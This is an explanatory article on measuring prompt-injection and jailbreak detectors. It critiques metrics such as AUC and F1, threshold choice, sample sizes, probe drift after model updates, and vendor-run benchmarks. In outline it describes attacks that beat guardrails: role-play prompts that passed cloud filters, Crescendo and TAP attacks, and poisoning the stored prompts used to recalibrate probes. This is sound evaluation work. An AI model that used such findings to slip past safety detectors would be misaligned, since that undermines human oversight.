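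AUC can't replace this comparison, because it includes thresholds that no one would use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity, using twelve families of jailbreaks and four open models. On one model, the MTK detector had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of jailbreaks that append an optimised string of text to a harmful request. With the threshold set for about 5% false positives (5.4% in the test), MTK caught only 11.4% of these attacks. When the false-positive rate rose to 7.6%, it caught all of them. The attacks had nearly identical scores, just below the first threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch them all.

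At a 1% target, none of the internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families, although their average AUCs were as high as 0.962. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that several injection detectors separated attacks from benign prompts reasonably well overall but performed poorly at strict thresholds.

Comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate also requires testing them on the same texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's private benchmark but only 46.8% of those in the dataset that Biswas used to set the threshold.

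Testers often set a detector's threshold using the same benign texts on which they report the result. Liu did this and noted that it favours the detectors, since a company that deploys one has to choose the threshold in advance. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign inputs, depending on the language model. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, since they calculate that the small sample alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. In Biswas's test, the Prompt Guard 2 threshold that flagged 1% of benign texts in the first dataset flagged between 14.5% and 19.2% in three other collections.

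### F1 and the share of attacks in the test

F1 changes with the share of attacks in the test, and a formula shows by how much. If D is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and p the share of inputs that are attacks, then:

F1 = 2pD / (p + pD + (1 − p)F)

The table below is for a guardrail that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign inputs. The last column gives the F1 of a filter that flags every input, which is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of inputs that are attacks.

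| Share of attacks | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.5% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 95.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In all three rows, the guardrail catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign inputs. As attacks become rarer, accuracy rises slightly because the guardrail is right more often about benign inputs than about attacks. But false alarms make up more of what it flags, so F1 falls. A vendor can therefore raise its F1 score by adding attacks to the test, and F1 scores from tests with different mixes of attacks and benign inputs aren't comparable.

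Goehausen and Sousa report that flagging every text would give an F1 of 84.4% on their data, which implies that about 73% of the texts were attacks. Their F1 of 97.4% at the stricter threshold is therefore 13 points above that of a filter that flags everything. The share of attacks also affects which threshold scores better. On their data, the looser threshold has the higher F1, at 98.7%. With the same detection and false-positive rates but only 10% attacks, F1 would be about 84% for the looser threshold and 93% for the stricter one. With 1% attacks, the figures would be about 32% and 65%. A company that chose its threshold by maximising F1 on an attack-heavy test would therefore choose badly for mostly benign traffic.

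Giving both classes equal weight removes the effect of the mix of attacks and benign inputs, but F1 still ignores the benign inputs that a filter correctly passes. *REALIS* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, used equal weights. In one part of the test, a detector ranked second with an F1 of 0.68, although it wrongly flagged 59% of the real images. Flagging every image would have scored 0.67. A buyer who saw the false-positive rate beside the F1 would have known to avoid this detector.

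### A threshold for each dataset, or one for all

When a test covers several datasets, the tester can choose a new threshold for each. A detector might do best at 0.3 on emails, where the attacks score low, and at 0.8 on support requests, where some harmless messages score high. Reporting the best result on each dataset makes the detector look better than it will be in use. A customer's traffic arrives without labels marking the attacks, so the customer can't choose thresholds this way.

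Gate AI's results show how much the choice of threshold can change a score. On 125 texts from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, the filter had an F1 of 80.2% at the threshold Goehausen and Sousa used for all their data. When they reset the threshold for BIPIA alone, F1 rose to 91.9%. This moved Gate AI from below a rival detector's published score of 88.0% to above it.

Their remedy is the single threshold mentioned earlier, which keeps false positives at or below 1% across all the data combined. They combined 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks, divided them into five parts, and scored each part with a version of the detector trained on the other four. The false-positive rate is above 1% on some datasets and below it on others. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), a post announcing the paper, says that using one threshold lowers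 F1 by a few points compared with tuning for each dataset.

This method is sound, and a buyer learns more from it than from separately tuned scores. The tester still has to make some choices, such as how to combine results across datasets. The 95.4% detection rate comes from pooling all the attacks, which gives large datasets more weight. Averaging the datasets' individual detection rates at the same threshold gives 92.7%.

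The paper also gives two accounts of how the authors chose the threshold. One passage describes a search over the same predictions used for the final scores, and another describes choosing it on separate data. With one threshold and thousands of texts, the two methods would probably give similar scores.

Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 can give very different values from one training run to the next. When Goehausen and Sousa did this separately for each of five training runs, without the 1% limit, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. They describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, but a range of 0.45 is wide. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) got thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904 for one detector by changing only the random seed used in training.

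When comparing Gate AI with other products, Goehausen and Sousa set its threshold to match the competitor's published false-positive rate on each dataset, so that neither product wins just because it flags more. The matching has weaknesses, some of which they point out. They choose the threshold on the same texts that they then score, which slightly favours Gate AI. Three of the comparisons with Lakera assume a false-positive rate of 1% because the source gave none for Lakera on those datasets. For other competitors, a note to the main table explains that a matched result appears only where resetting the threshold improved Gate AI's score, so those rows are a favourable selection of head-to-head results.

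### The thresholds a customer can choose

A customer may not be able to run a product at the operating point used in the vendor's test, even if the vendor discloses it. In June 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that lets a developer's program request a check at any step of an agent's work but does not block anything itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), it returns numeric scores so that developers can apply their own thresholds.

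This gives customers more control than AWS's standard guardrails, where they choose a filter strength of none, low, medium or high. But AWS's *Score definitions* lists only six possible scores for prompt attacks: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Apart from a threshold of 0, which flags everything, customers have five settings that differ in effect. A threshold of 0.5 does the same as one of 0.6, since no text can score between them. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.61 stops the application from flagging text that scored 0.6.

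Rounding the scores in the invented test down to these six values removes some of the customer's options. At 0.8 the detector now catches 50% of attacks with 5% false positives, and at 0.6 it catches 60% with 10%. The customer can no longer get 60% detection with 5% false positives, or use the strictest useful setting, which caught 30% of attacks with no false positives. A real customer who wants 1% false positives could similarly find that one setting gives 3% and the next gives 0.2%.

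Developers can easily overlook that the score takes only six values, because the technical reference for the result, AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*, describes it only as a number from 0.0 to 1.0. AWS defines the score as how strongly the text matches the description of an attack, and says that it does not express how sure the model is. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of texts with that score are attacks. The documentation gives no detection or false-positive rate for any of the six values, so customers have to measure these on their own traffic.

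AWS returns separate scores for jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt. An application that blocks a text when any of these scores is high combines the false alarms of all three checks. If each check wrongly flags 1% of benign texts, the application wrongly blocks between 1% and 3% of them, depending on how often the checks flag the same texts.

Some guardrails offer no threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that guardrails built on language models typically answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", which fixes the operating point. A customer who sees only that word can't vary the threshold, but a tester with access to the model's probabilities for each word can recover a score and do so, as Biswas did with a judge's "Yes" and "No" answers.

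### How many texts a test needs

Even with a stated threshold and a sensible mix, a detection rate is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a measured rate p on n attacks, Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives limits of:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

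The size of the test makes a large difference to how much an advertised 98% can support.

| Attacks in the test | Attacks caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 500 | 490 | 96.4% to 98.9% |
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 97.6% to 98.4% |

A product that catches 98% of 500 test attacks could plausibly let through anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6% of attacks, a threefold difference. On a test of this size, a score of 98% is not clearly better than 97%.

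Claims of low false-positive rates need still more data. If the true rate were 0.5%, a test of n benign texts would produce no false alarms with probability 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 598 texts. A vendor needs about 600 benign texts with no false alarms to support a claim of "below 0.5%", the rate that Check Point gives for Lakera. With one false alarm, it needs about 950. A claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000 texts with no false alarms. Lakera's worked example has 3 false alarms in 950 benign prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.8%.

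Small benign sets also make the detection rate less certain, because the highest-scoring benign texts determine the threshold. *BioFirewall* (2026) evaluates a biosecurity filter that screens genetic sequences. Its test had 100 negative sequences, so a 1% false-positive rate meant exactly one false alarm. The filter's detection rate at that threshold was 63.0%, with a 95% interval from 45.0% to 97.7%. A different sample of negative sequences could have moved the threshold and changed the detection rate by tens of points.

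These calculations assume that the texts are independent, but the attacks in a test set often aren't. Tehabsim and colleagues used one set of 500 jailbreaks that all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the added string. The MTK detector caught 0.2% of them on one model and 100% on another. Five hundred such prompts provide much less information than 500 unrelated attacks, so the usual formula gives an interval that is far too narrow. Such intervals also don't account for types of attack that the test left out.

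### When the model changes and the threshold stays

A well-chosen threshold can later stop working. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activity of the language model they protect. A probe needs little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. But when the developer replaces the model with a new version, the probe receives different numbers for the same prompt.

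Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 harmful and benign prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates of open models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and made 1,000 draws of the benign prompts used to set and test the threshold. They counted a threshold as failing if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

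In the first group of nine cases, mostly updates from a raw model to one trained to follow instructions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell to half or less in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the gap. With a 5% target instead of 1%, six of the 18 thresholds failed.

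The largest increase in false positives came from an update to the open model Mistral 7B, which raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a vendor that retested only with attacks would have seen a big improvement. A later Mistral update cut detection from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC hardly changed in either case, and it never changed by more than 0.0058 across all 18 updates. An update can raise or lower nearly all the scores together, which keeps attacks ranked above benign prompts but moves many texts across a fixed threshold.

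The study covers only open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim make no claims about specific products. A separate text classifier doesn't read the internal activity of the model it protects, so changing that model wouldn't affect it. Its scores could still shift if the vendor retrained the classifier, and a customer of a hosted service might not notice. An accuracy figure from before the retraining would then describe a different operating point.

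The repair takes fairly little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases in the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It didn't always restore detection. For the first Mistral update, the detection rate after the reset was 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. The stored prompts also need protection, because when the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored very high, the reset raised the threshold so far that the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

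## Benchmarks run by the vendors themselves

Several guardrail companies publish benchmarks that compare their own detectors with rival products. Most include a detection rate, a false-positive rate and some description of the test data, so they are more informative than a bare claim of "99% efficacy". But each company chooses the data, labels and settings for its own benchmark, and its product nearly always ranks first.

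### Lakera's PINT

Lakera's advertised score of 97.7% comes from the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). Lakera built the first version from 3,007 English inputs in five categories.

| Category | Contents | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompt injections | attacks from public datasets | flag |
| Internal prompt injections | attacks from Lakera's own database, some of them from its game Gandalf | flag |
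| Hard negatives | harmless texts with words or patterns that often appear in injections | pass |
| Chat | real messages from users to chatbots | pass |
| Documents | public documents from the internet | pass |

Lakera writes that its PINT benchmark measures how well a product detects true positives and minimises false negatives. Those are the same thing, so Lakera presumably meant "minimises false positives", which three of the five categories test. Lakera also says the ratio of attacks to benign inputs closely mirrors what it sees in practice, but doesn't give the ratio.

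The code for running Lakera's PINT benchmark and the results are public, but the inputs are not. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera says it withholds them to prevent overfitting, which it claims has already spoiled every public injection benchmark. Lakera can also issue new versions of PINT if products overfit to it. Researchers and rival vendors can ask Lakera for access or send in results for their own products.

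One of PINT's categories comes from known public datasets, although the same page describes the test as not relying on them. If a rival product was trained on those datasets, its training data may include part of the test.

Lakera says that its own detector "is not - and will never be - directly trained" on PINT's inputs. The word "directly" matters because Lakera also owns a large collection of other attacks from Gandalf, the game that supplied part of the test. If the detector was trained on those attacks, it learned from many inputs similar to the ones in the test. Most rivals have had far less of this material to train on, although Lakera has publicly released a small Gandalf dataset.

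Lakera's filter has an undated PINT score of 97.7%, but Lakera's announcement doesn't give the formula for the score. If the score is a balanced accuracy, and the 0.16% false-positive rate Lakera lists beside it comes from the same test, the filter caught about 95.6% of the attacks. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails scored 92.8% in February 2025, about five points below Lakera's score.

### GuardionAI's leaderboard

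GuardionAI, which sells a detector called ModernGuard, publishes a leaderboard that ranks guardrails by F1. It lists eight products but has results for only four. The last column below is calculated from the detection and false-positive rates.

| Product | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI) | 84.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
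| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 27.9% | 2.4% | 93.5% | 43.0% | 62.8% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 10.7% | 4.7% | 76.4% | 18.7% | 53.0% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 5.7% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 10.8% | 52.7% |

ModernGuard wrongly flags about one benign text in six, while Bedrock flags three in a thousand. At this setting, ModernGuard would be impractical for a company that blocks every flagged message. GuardionAI reports only one operating point for each product, so readers can't tell how many attacks ModernGuard would catch at Bedrock's false-positive rate.

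Ranking by F1 hides this problem because the test contains so many attacks. The precision figures imply that attacks made up more than half of the inputs, probably about 59%. A filter that flagged every input would have an F1 of about 74% on this test, which would put it in second place, about 30 points ahead of Microsoft.

GuardionAI calls the tests in its *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* independent and repeatable. But the company makes ModernGuard, one of the products tested, and it publishes neither the prompts nor the date of the guardrail test.

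GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1*, the model card for a newer detector, has a second version of the results, dated 10 January 2026. The F1 scores are the same, but the leaderboard's precision and recall figures appear under the headings "English" and "Multilingual". The leaderboard's labels are almost certainly right, because Bedrock's F1 of 10.8% is the harmonic mean of 96.3% and 5.7%. If the card's headings were right, Bedrock would score 96.3% in English and 5.7% across languages, which would explain its good result on PINT. The card also gives Bedrock a false-negative rate of 5.1%, where the leaderboard has 94.3%. A filter that missed only 5.1% of attacks, with the card's 1.9% false-positive rate, would have an F1 above 90%.

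### Bedrock at 53% and at 92.8%

Even with the leaderboard's labels, Bedrock's two results differ widely. Its balanced accuracy on GuardionAI's test is (5.7 + 99.7) / 2 = 52.7%, and a filter that never flagged anything would get 50%. If the PINT score of 92.8% is also a balanced accuracy, Bedrock must have caught at least 85.6% of PINT's attacks, because a perfect record on benign inputs would contribute only 50 percentage points.

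| Difference | PINT | GuardionAI | Documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | public datasets and Lakera's own collection | 30 categories, including conversations that escalate over several turns | yes, in outline |
| Language | English in the first version | several, not listed | yes, in outline |
| Sensitivity setting | not in Lakera's announcement | medium to medium-high | for GuardionAI only |
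| Product version | from before AWS introduced its Standard tier | tier not stated | for PINT only |
| Tags around user text | not in Lakera's announcement | not stated | no |
| Formula | not in Lakera's announcement | F1, with the rates behind it | for GuardionAI only |

GuardionAI used three kinds of attack: single prompts, Crescendo attacks and TAP. A Crescendo attack starts with harmless messages and works up to the harmful one over several turns. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is a program that writes many versions of an attack, drops those that fail and refines the rest. A filter that reads one message at a time has little to detect in the opening turns of a Crescendo attack. GuardionAI doesn't say whether it counted each of those turns as a missed attack. Doing so could greatly lower the detection rate.

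Language probably matters too. Bedrock's Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish for prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. GuardionAI tuned its newer detector on eleven languages, eight of which the Classic tier doesn't cover. If the leaderboard test used those eleven equally, and Bedrock caught 85.6% of attacks in its three supported languages and none in the others, its detection rate would be about 23%. Language could therefore explain much, but not all, of the fall.

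The change of version should have helped Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) dates the Standard tier, which supports up to 60 languages, to June 2025, four months after the PINT run. In its own tests, AWS found a 30% improvement in recall for prompt attacks over the Classic tier. If GuardionAI used the Standard tier, neither the language explanation nor the version explanation accounts for much.

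GuardionAI may also have left out the tags that some AWS commands require around user text. But Bedrock caught some of the attacks, so its filter must have run at least part of the time.

The formula could explain almost none of the gap or almost all of it. If PINT reported plain accuracy and attacks made up 7% of its inputs, a filter with the error rates GuardionAI measured would score about 93%. If PINT reported balanced accuracy, the same filter could not reach that score with any mix of inputs.

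On the published evidence, different attacks and unsupported languages seem the most likely causes, but nobody outside the two companies can separate their effects. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, labels, metric, threshold and testing software. Bedrock's two scores do not share a dataset revision, and may differ in other ways too.

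### Alice's report

Alice, a security company called ActiveFence until 2026, sells a guardrail named WonderFence. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes the company's test of six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. The attacks included role-play, disguised requests and injections meant to produce hate speech or misinformation. Some of the benign prompts, such as a student's question about how a denial-of-service attack works, contained risky words.

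| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 82.6% | 5.4% | 0.857 |
| ProtectAI | 72.3% | 27.5% | 0.643 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 51.1% | 7.0% | 0.621 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 46.3% | 9.8% | 0.561 |
| Deepset | 95.5% | 77.0% | 0.558 |
| Prompt Shields | 27.3% | 2.8% | 0.412 |

Alice's detector missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than Bedrock and Prompt Guard 2, so its lead over them on this test doesn't depend on the metric. The comparison with Microsoft is less clear, because Prompt Shields raised about half as many false alarms as Alice's detector. Microsoft's last place is partly due to the use of F1. The published rates imply that about 35% of the prompts were attacks, and a filter that flagged every prompt would then score 0.51, which is higher than Prompt Shields' score.

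Bedrock's F1 was 0.382 in French, 0.229 in Dutch and 0.011 in Chinese. It must have caught almost nothing in Chinese, as a customer would expect of the Classic tier from AWS's documentation. Johnston's summary doesn't identify the tier tested, and AWS had offered the Standard tier, which supports Dutch and Chinese, for about two months when the summary appeared.

### NeuralTrust's two comparisons

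NeuralTrust describes its July 2026 tests in much more detail. Its jailbreak test used 21,600 prompts, half of them attacks, in nine languages and five settings such as banking and airlines. The company reports the threshold, the date, the cloud region and the Bedrock tier (Standard), and breaks down the results by language, industry and type of attack.

At its main threshold of 0.85, NeuralTrust's detector caught 92.0% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of benign prompts. Bedrock caught 74.1% of jailbreaks at its most sensitive setting, 67.0% at the middle one and 44.8% at the least sensitive. Prompt Shields caught 33.0%. Bedrock and Prompt Shields both had a false-positive rate of 0.0%, which on 10,800 benign prompts means at most five false alarms each, against about 250 for NeuralTrust. Even at NeuralTrust's strictest published threshold, its rate was 2.1%. These figures contradict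 NeuralTrust's claim that it leads "at matched false-positive rates".

The difference in false-alarm rates could reverse the ranking for a customer. If 100 of 10,000 requests were jailbreaks, NeuralTrust would catch 92 of them and raise about 228 false alarms, while Bedrock would catch 74 and raise fewer than five. NeuralTrust's 2.3% false-alarm rate is also an average across settings, which range from 0.6% for airlines to 5.7% for energy companies.

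NeuralTrust admits that the benchmark uses the company's own attack categories and industry scenarios, which it calls a home-field advantage. The company has a larger advantage in the test of its separate detector for indirect injections. It trained the detector on one part of a collection drawn from 12 sources and tested it on a held-out part. The detector caught 99.8% of the injections, with 0.6% false positives. Holding texts back prevents the detector from memorising the answers, but the test attacks still come from the same sources as the training attacks and share their style and templates. NeuralTrust discloses this overlap, and ran no rival products on the data.

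Two of the seven attack groups contain 94% of the injections, and the detector caught nearly all of those. It caught about 96% of the remaining 615, and 43 of the 53 injections (81%) planted in pages for browser agents. The unweighted average detection rate across the seven groups is 96.5%.

NeuralTrust's later figures suggest how much the shared sources matter. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Detection* (El Qadi, 2025), a company article updated in October 2026, reports a detection rate of 76.8% for injections in emails and other content that agents retrieve. In July, the rate was 100% for the group that included poisoned emails and web pages. The two groups don't cover quite the same material and the detector may have changed, but a buyer who relied on the July figure would have expected almost no misses.

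The October article also compares four vendors on public datasets. JailbreakBench supplies attack prompts generated by algorithms and plain harmful requests. HarmBench has 510 varied harmful requests, and XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Test | NeuralTrust | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench attack prompts, detected | 94.9% | 92.0% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
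| JailbreakBench harmful requests, detected | 95.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, detected | 63.7% | 67.8% | 54.0% | 35.5% |
| XSTest, wrongly flagged | 19.6% | 11.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% |

Google does best in two of the four rows, and El Qadi says so in the opening summary. This is rare in a vendor's benchmark and makes the article more believable. The other two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Each JailbreakBench set has 100 prompts, so NeuralTrust leads Google by about three attack prompts. A full set of 100 can only give whole percentages, so 94.9%, 82.8% and 78.4% must come from a different number of prompts. On the harmful requests, NeuralTrust combined two of its detectors.

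El Qadi also equates the 12-point lead over AWS with 1.2 million more undetected attacks a month for a company with 10 million prompts. That would be true only if every prompt were an attack. If 1% were, the difference would be about 12,000. The test dates are also unclear. According to the article, all vendors were tested in the same week, but the AWS and Microsoft results are from July and the others from October.

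### Who came first

Other vendors' tests follow the same pattern. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their company's DKnownAI Guard against three rivals on 1,018 texts from eight public datasets. All the texts came from collections of harmful inputs, but reviewers reread them and relabelled 166 as harmless. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of the attacks, Lakera 95.3%, Bedrock 87.2% and Microsoft 83.9%. DKnownAI Guard also let through the most harmless texts, but its lead over Bedrock was only 150 to 149, so one different label could have produced a tie.

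Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* gives the company's jailbreak detector a score of 0.8118 and the general language model Claude 3 Haiku 0.8101. Based on these scores, Guardrails AI names its own product the top performer. The model card *GA Guard Thinking*, from the vendor General Analysis, reports an average F1 of 0.906 for the company's largest guard and between 0.62 and 0.74 for cloud products. One of the three datasets in that average has no benign texts, so a guard's tendency to raise false alarms does not lower its score there. AIShield, part of Bosch, reports that its product clearly beats competing guardrails on jailbreak tests.

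| Benchmark | Run by | First place | Can others rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINT | Lakera | Lakera, ahead of Bedrock | with Lakera's permission |
| Prompt security leaderboard | GuardionAI | GuardionAI | no, prompts not published |
| August 2025 report | Alice | Alice | no dataset in the summary |
| July 2026 report | NeuralTrust | NeuralTrust | no, the test set is internal |
| October 2026 comparison | NeuralTrust | NeuralTrust on two tests, Google on two | yes, for the public datasets |
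| Agent guardrail comparison | DKnownAI | DKnownAI | in part: public sources, but no list of the texts or new labels |
| Jailbreaking index | Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | yes, the dataset is public |
| Gate AI paper | Constellation Network | Gate AI on eight ranked benchmarks, not all | yes, for the public datasets |

Chance doesn't explain the results in this table, but they can all be true because the benchmarks rarely compare the winning products with each other. GuardionAI, Alice and NeuralTrust did not publish results for one another's products. They all tested Bedrock and Prompt Shields, which usually finished near the bottom. A specialist detector may well be better than a cloud platform's filter, and several could be, but the table doesn't help a buyer choose between the specialists.

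Vendors also choose which results to publish, which favours their own products. A company whose product came fourth would have little reason to publish the test, and could change the data or the detector and try again without readers seeing the first result.

### Fresh attacks and a stake in the result

Vendors have some advantages as testers. They see attacks on real customers, often before the attacks appear in public datasets, and Lakera collects more attacks from people who play its game Gandalf. NeuralTrust searches its customers' traffic for its detectors' mistakes, groups them and generates new examples of each kind, which an academic group would struggle to do. Vendors also have the staff to label tens of thousands of texts in nine or thirteen languages.

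Access to new attacks also gives a vendor's own product an advantage in its benchmark. A vendor that finds a new kind of attack will naturally use it for training as well as testing, while rival products first encounter it in the benchmark. NeuralTrust releases a retrained detector only if it beats the previous version on the benchmark. This is sensible quality control, but after many releases the company has selected its detector partly for doing well on that test, while AWS and Microsoft have not selected theirs that way.

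When a vendor runs a benchmark, its choices affect its rivals' scores as much as its own. In NeuralTrust's October row in the table below, the false-positive rates come from XSTest and the detection rates come from the JailbreakBench attack prompts.

| Benchmark | Bedrock: detected | Bedrock: wrongly flagged | Microsoft: detected | Microsoft: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | 5.7% | 0.3% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
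| Alice | 46.3% | 9.8% | 27.3% | 2.8% |
| NeuralTrust, July 2026 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| NeuralTrust, October 2026 | 82.8% | 26.0% | 78.4% | 28.0% |
| DKnownAI | 87.2% | 10.2% | 83.9% | 14.5% |

Bedrock's detection rate ranges from 6% to 87%, and Bedrock ranks behind Microsoft on GuardionAI's test but ahead on the others. Part of the range comes from differences in what counted as a detection. DKnownAI counted a text as blocked if any filter fired, including those for hate speech and violence, while GuardionAI turned on only the filters for injections and jailbreaks. Microsoft's results in the first three rows are close, at 27% to 33%. Prompt Shields probably does miss many attacks of the kinds these vendors collect. Every sponsor had a motive to make Microsoft look bad, but that wouldn't lead three companies with different data to nearly the same number.

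Public methods reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it. Goehausen and Sousa used public datasets to test Gate AI. They say the main remaining risk is that the original training data for the language models inside their detector may have included the test texts. They propose a follow-up with attacks that first appeared after that training.

*AgentShield Benchmark* has an open collection of 537 cases and a procedure for vendors that want to keep their detectors secret. The vendor submits a digital fingerprint of its detector. The organisers then reveal a random number that selects the cases, and the vendor runs the test on its own computers and returns signed results. The fingerprint stops a vendor from swapping in a different detector after it learns the cases, but not from training on the open collection beforehand. AgentGuard, the one product marked as using this procedure, leads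 with 98.4 points. The benchmark's page does not say whether its maintainer has ties to any of the ranked products.

A vendor can also pay for or support a test that somebody else runs. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, worked with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which tested NVIDIA's own guardrail models among others. Artificial Analysis ran the models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, says it did the analysis independently, and published the instructions it gave to each model that needed them. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the test of the open models, including NVIDIA's. The test covers harmful requests typed by users and leaves out the indirect injections that agent builders worry about.

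## What outside comparisons of commercial products found

In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (updated February 2026), Kumar tested Pangea's prompt injection detector, which had an advertised figure of 99%, on 200 attacks and 200 benign prompts. It caught 99.0% of the attacks, with a precision of 75.0%. These figures imply 198 attacks caught and 66 false alarms, so the detector wrongly flagged 33% of the benign prompts.

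The test therefore supported Pangea's 99% as a detection rate, but not as an accuracy figure, which is how Pangea once published it. Its accuracy in this test was 83.0%. Kumar chose benign prompts on subjects close to security, such as a question about how AI guardrails work, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower. A company whose users often ask about security could see a similar rate.

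Kumar's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that connects applications to several guardrail vendors, so it has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion that no single vendor is best at every task. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because Kumar tested only one product on injections, one on personal data and three on content moderation. Kumar also labelled each prompt separately for each vendor, so the same verdict on a prompt could count as right for one product and wrong for another.

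### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* identifies them only as Platforms 1, 2 and 3. The team switched on every safety filter, chose the most sensitive setting for each, and ran the same language model on all three platforms.

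The 1,000 benign prompts included encyclopedia questions, maths problems, Python code to review and requests for images. Some contained words that look dangerous out of context, such as "kill switch". The 123 attacks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Unit 42 picked them from a set of 300 because human reviewers had judged them successful in earlier tests.

| Input filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
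|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, of 123 | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (93%) |
| Benign prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| – code review | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| – maths | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| – encyclopedia questions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| – image requests | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| F1, calculated from the counts | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Platform 3 blocked the most attacks, but it blocked only two more of the 123 than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance. It also blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2, so this test gave almost no reason to prefer it.

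All the false alarms on Platforms 1 and 2 were code review requests, the only kind of harmless request that all three platforms blocked. One blocked prompt contained a Python script for plotting complex data in two or three dimensions. Unit 42 suggests that the filters react to keywords or formatting that also occur in malicious code. On Platform 3, maths requests made up 95 of the 131 false alarms, so a tutoring service on that platform would probably see a false-positive rate above 13.1%, and a travel agency a lower one.

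Most of the attacks that got past the input filters used role play, either telling the model to act as a character or putting the harmful request into a story. Role play accounted for 42 of the 51 missed attacks that Unit 42 sorted for Platform 1, 10 of 11 for Platform 2 and 7 of 9 for Platform 3. Platform 1 blocked 65 of 123 attacks, so it should have 58 misses, and Unit 42 does not account for the other seven. One prompt passed all three filters. It used a story dialogue to ask for an app feature that tracks people's location without their consent.

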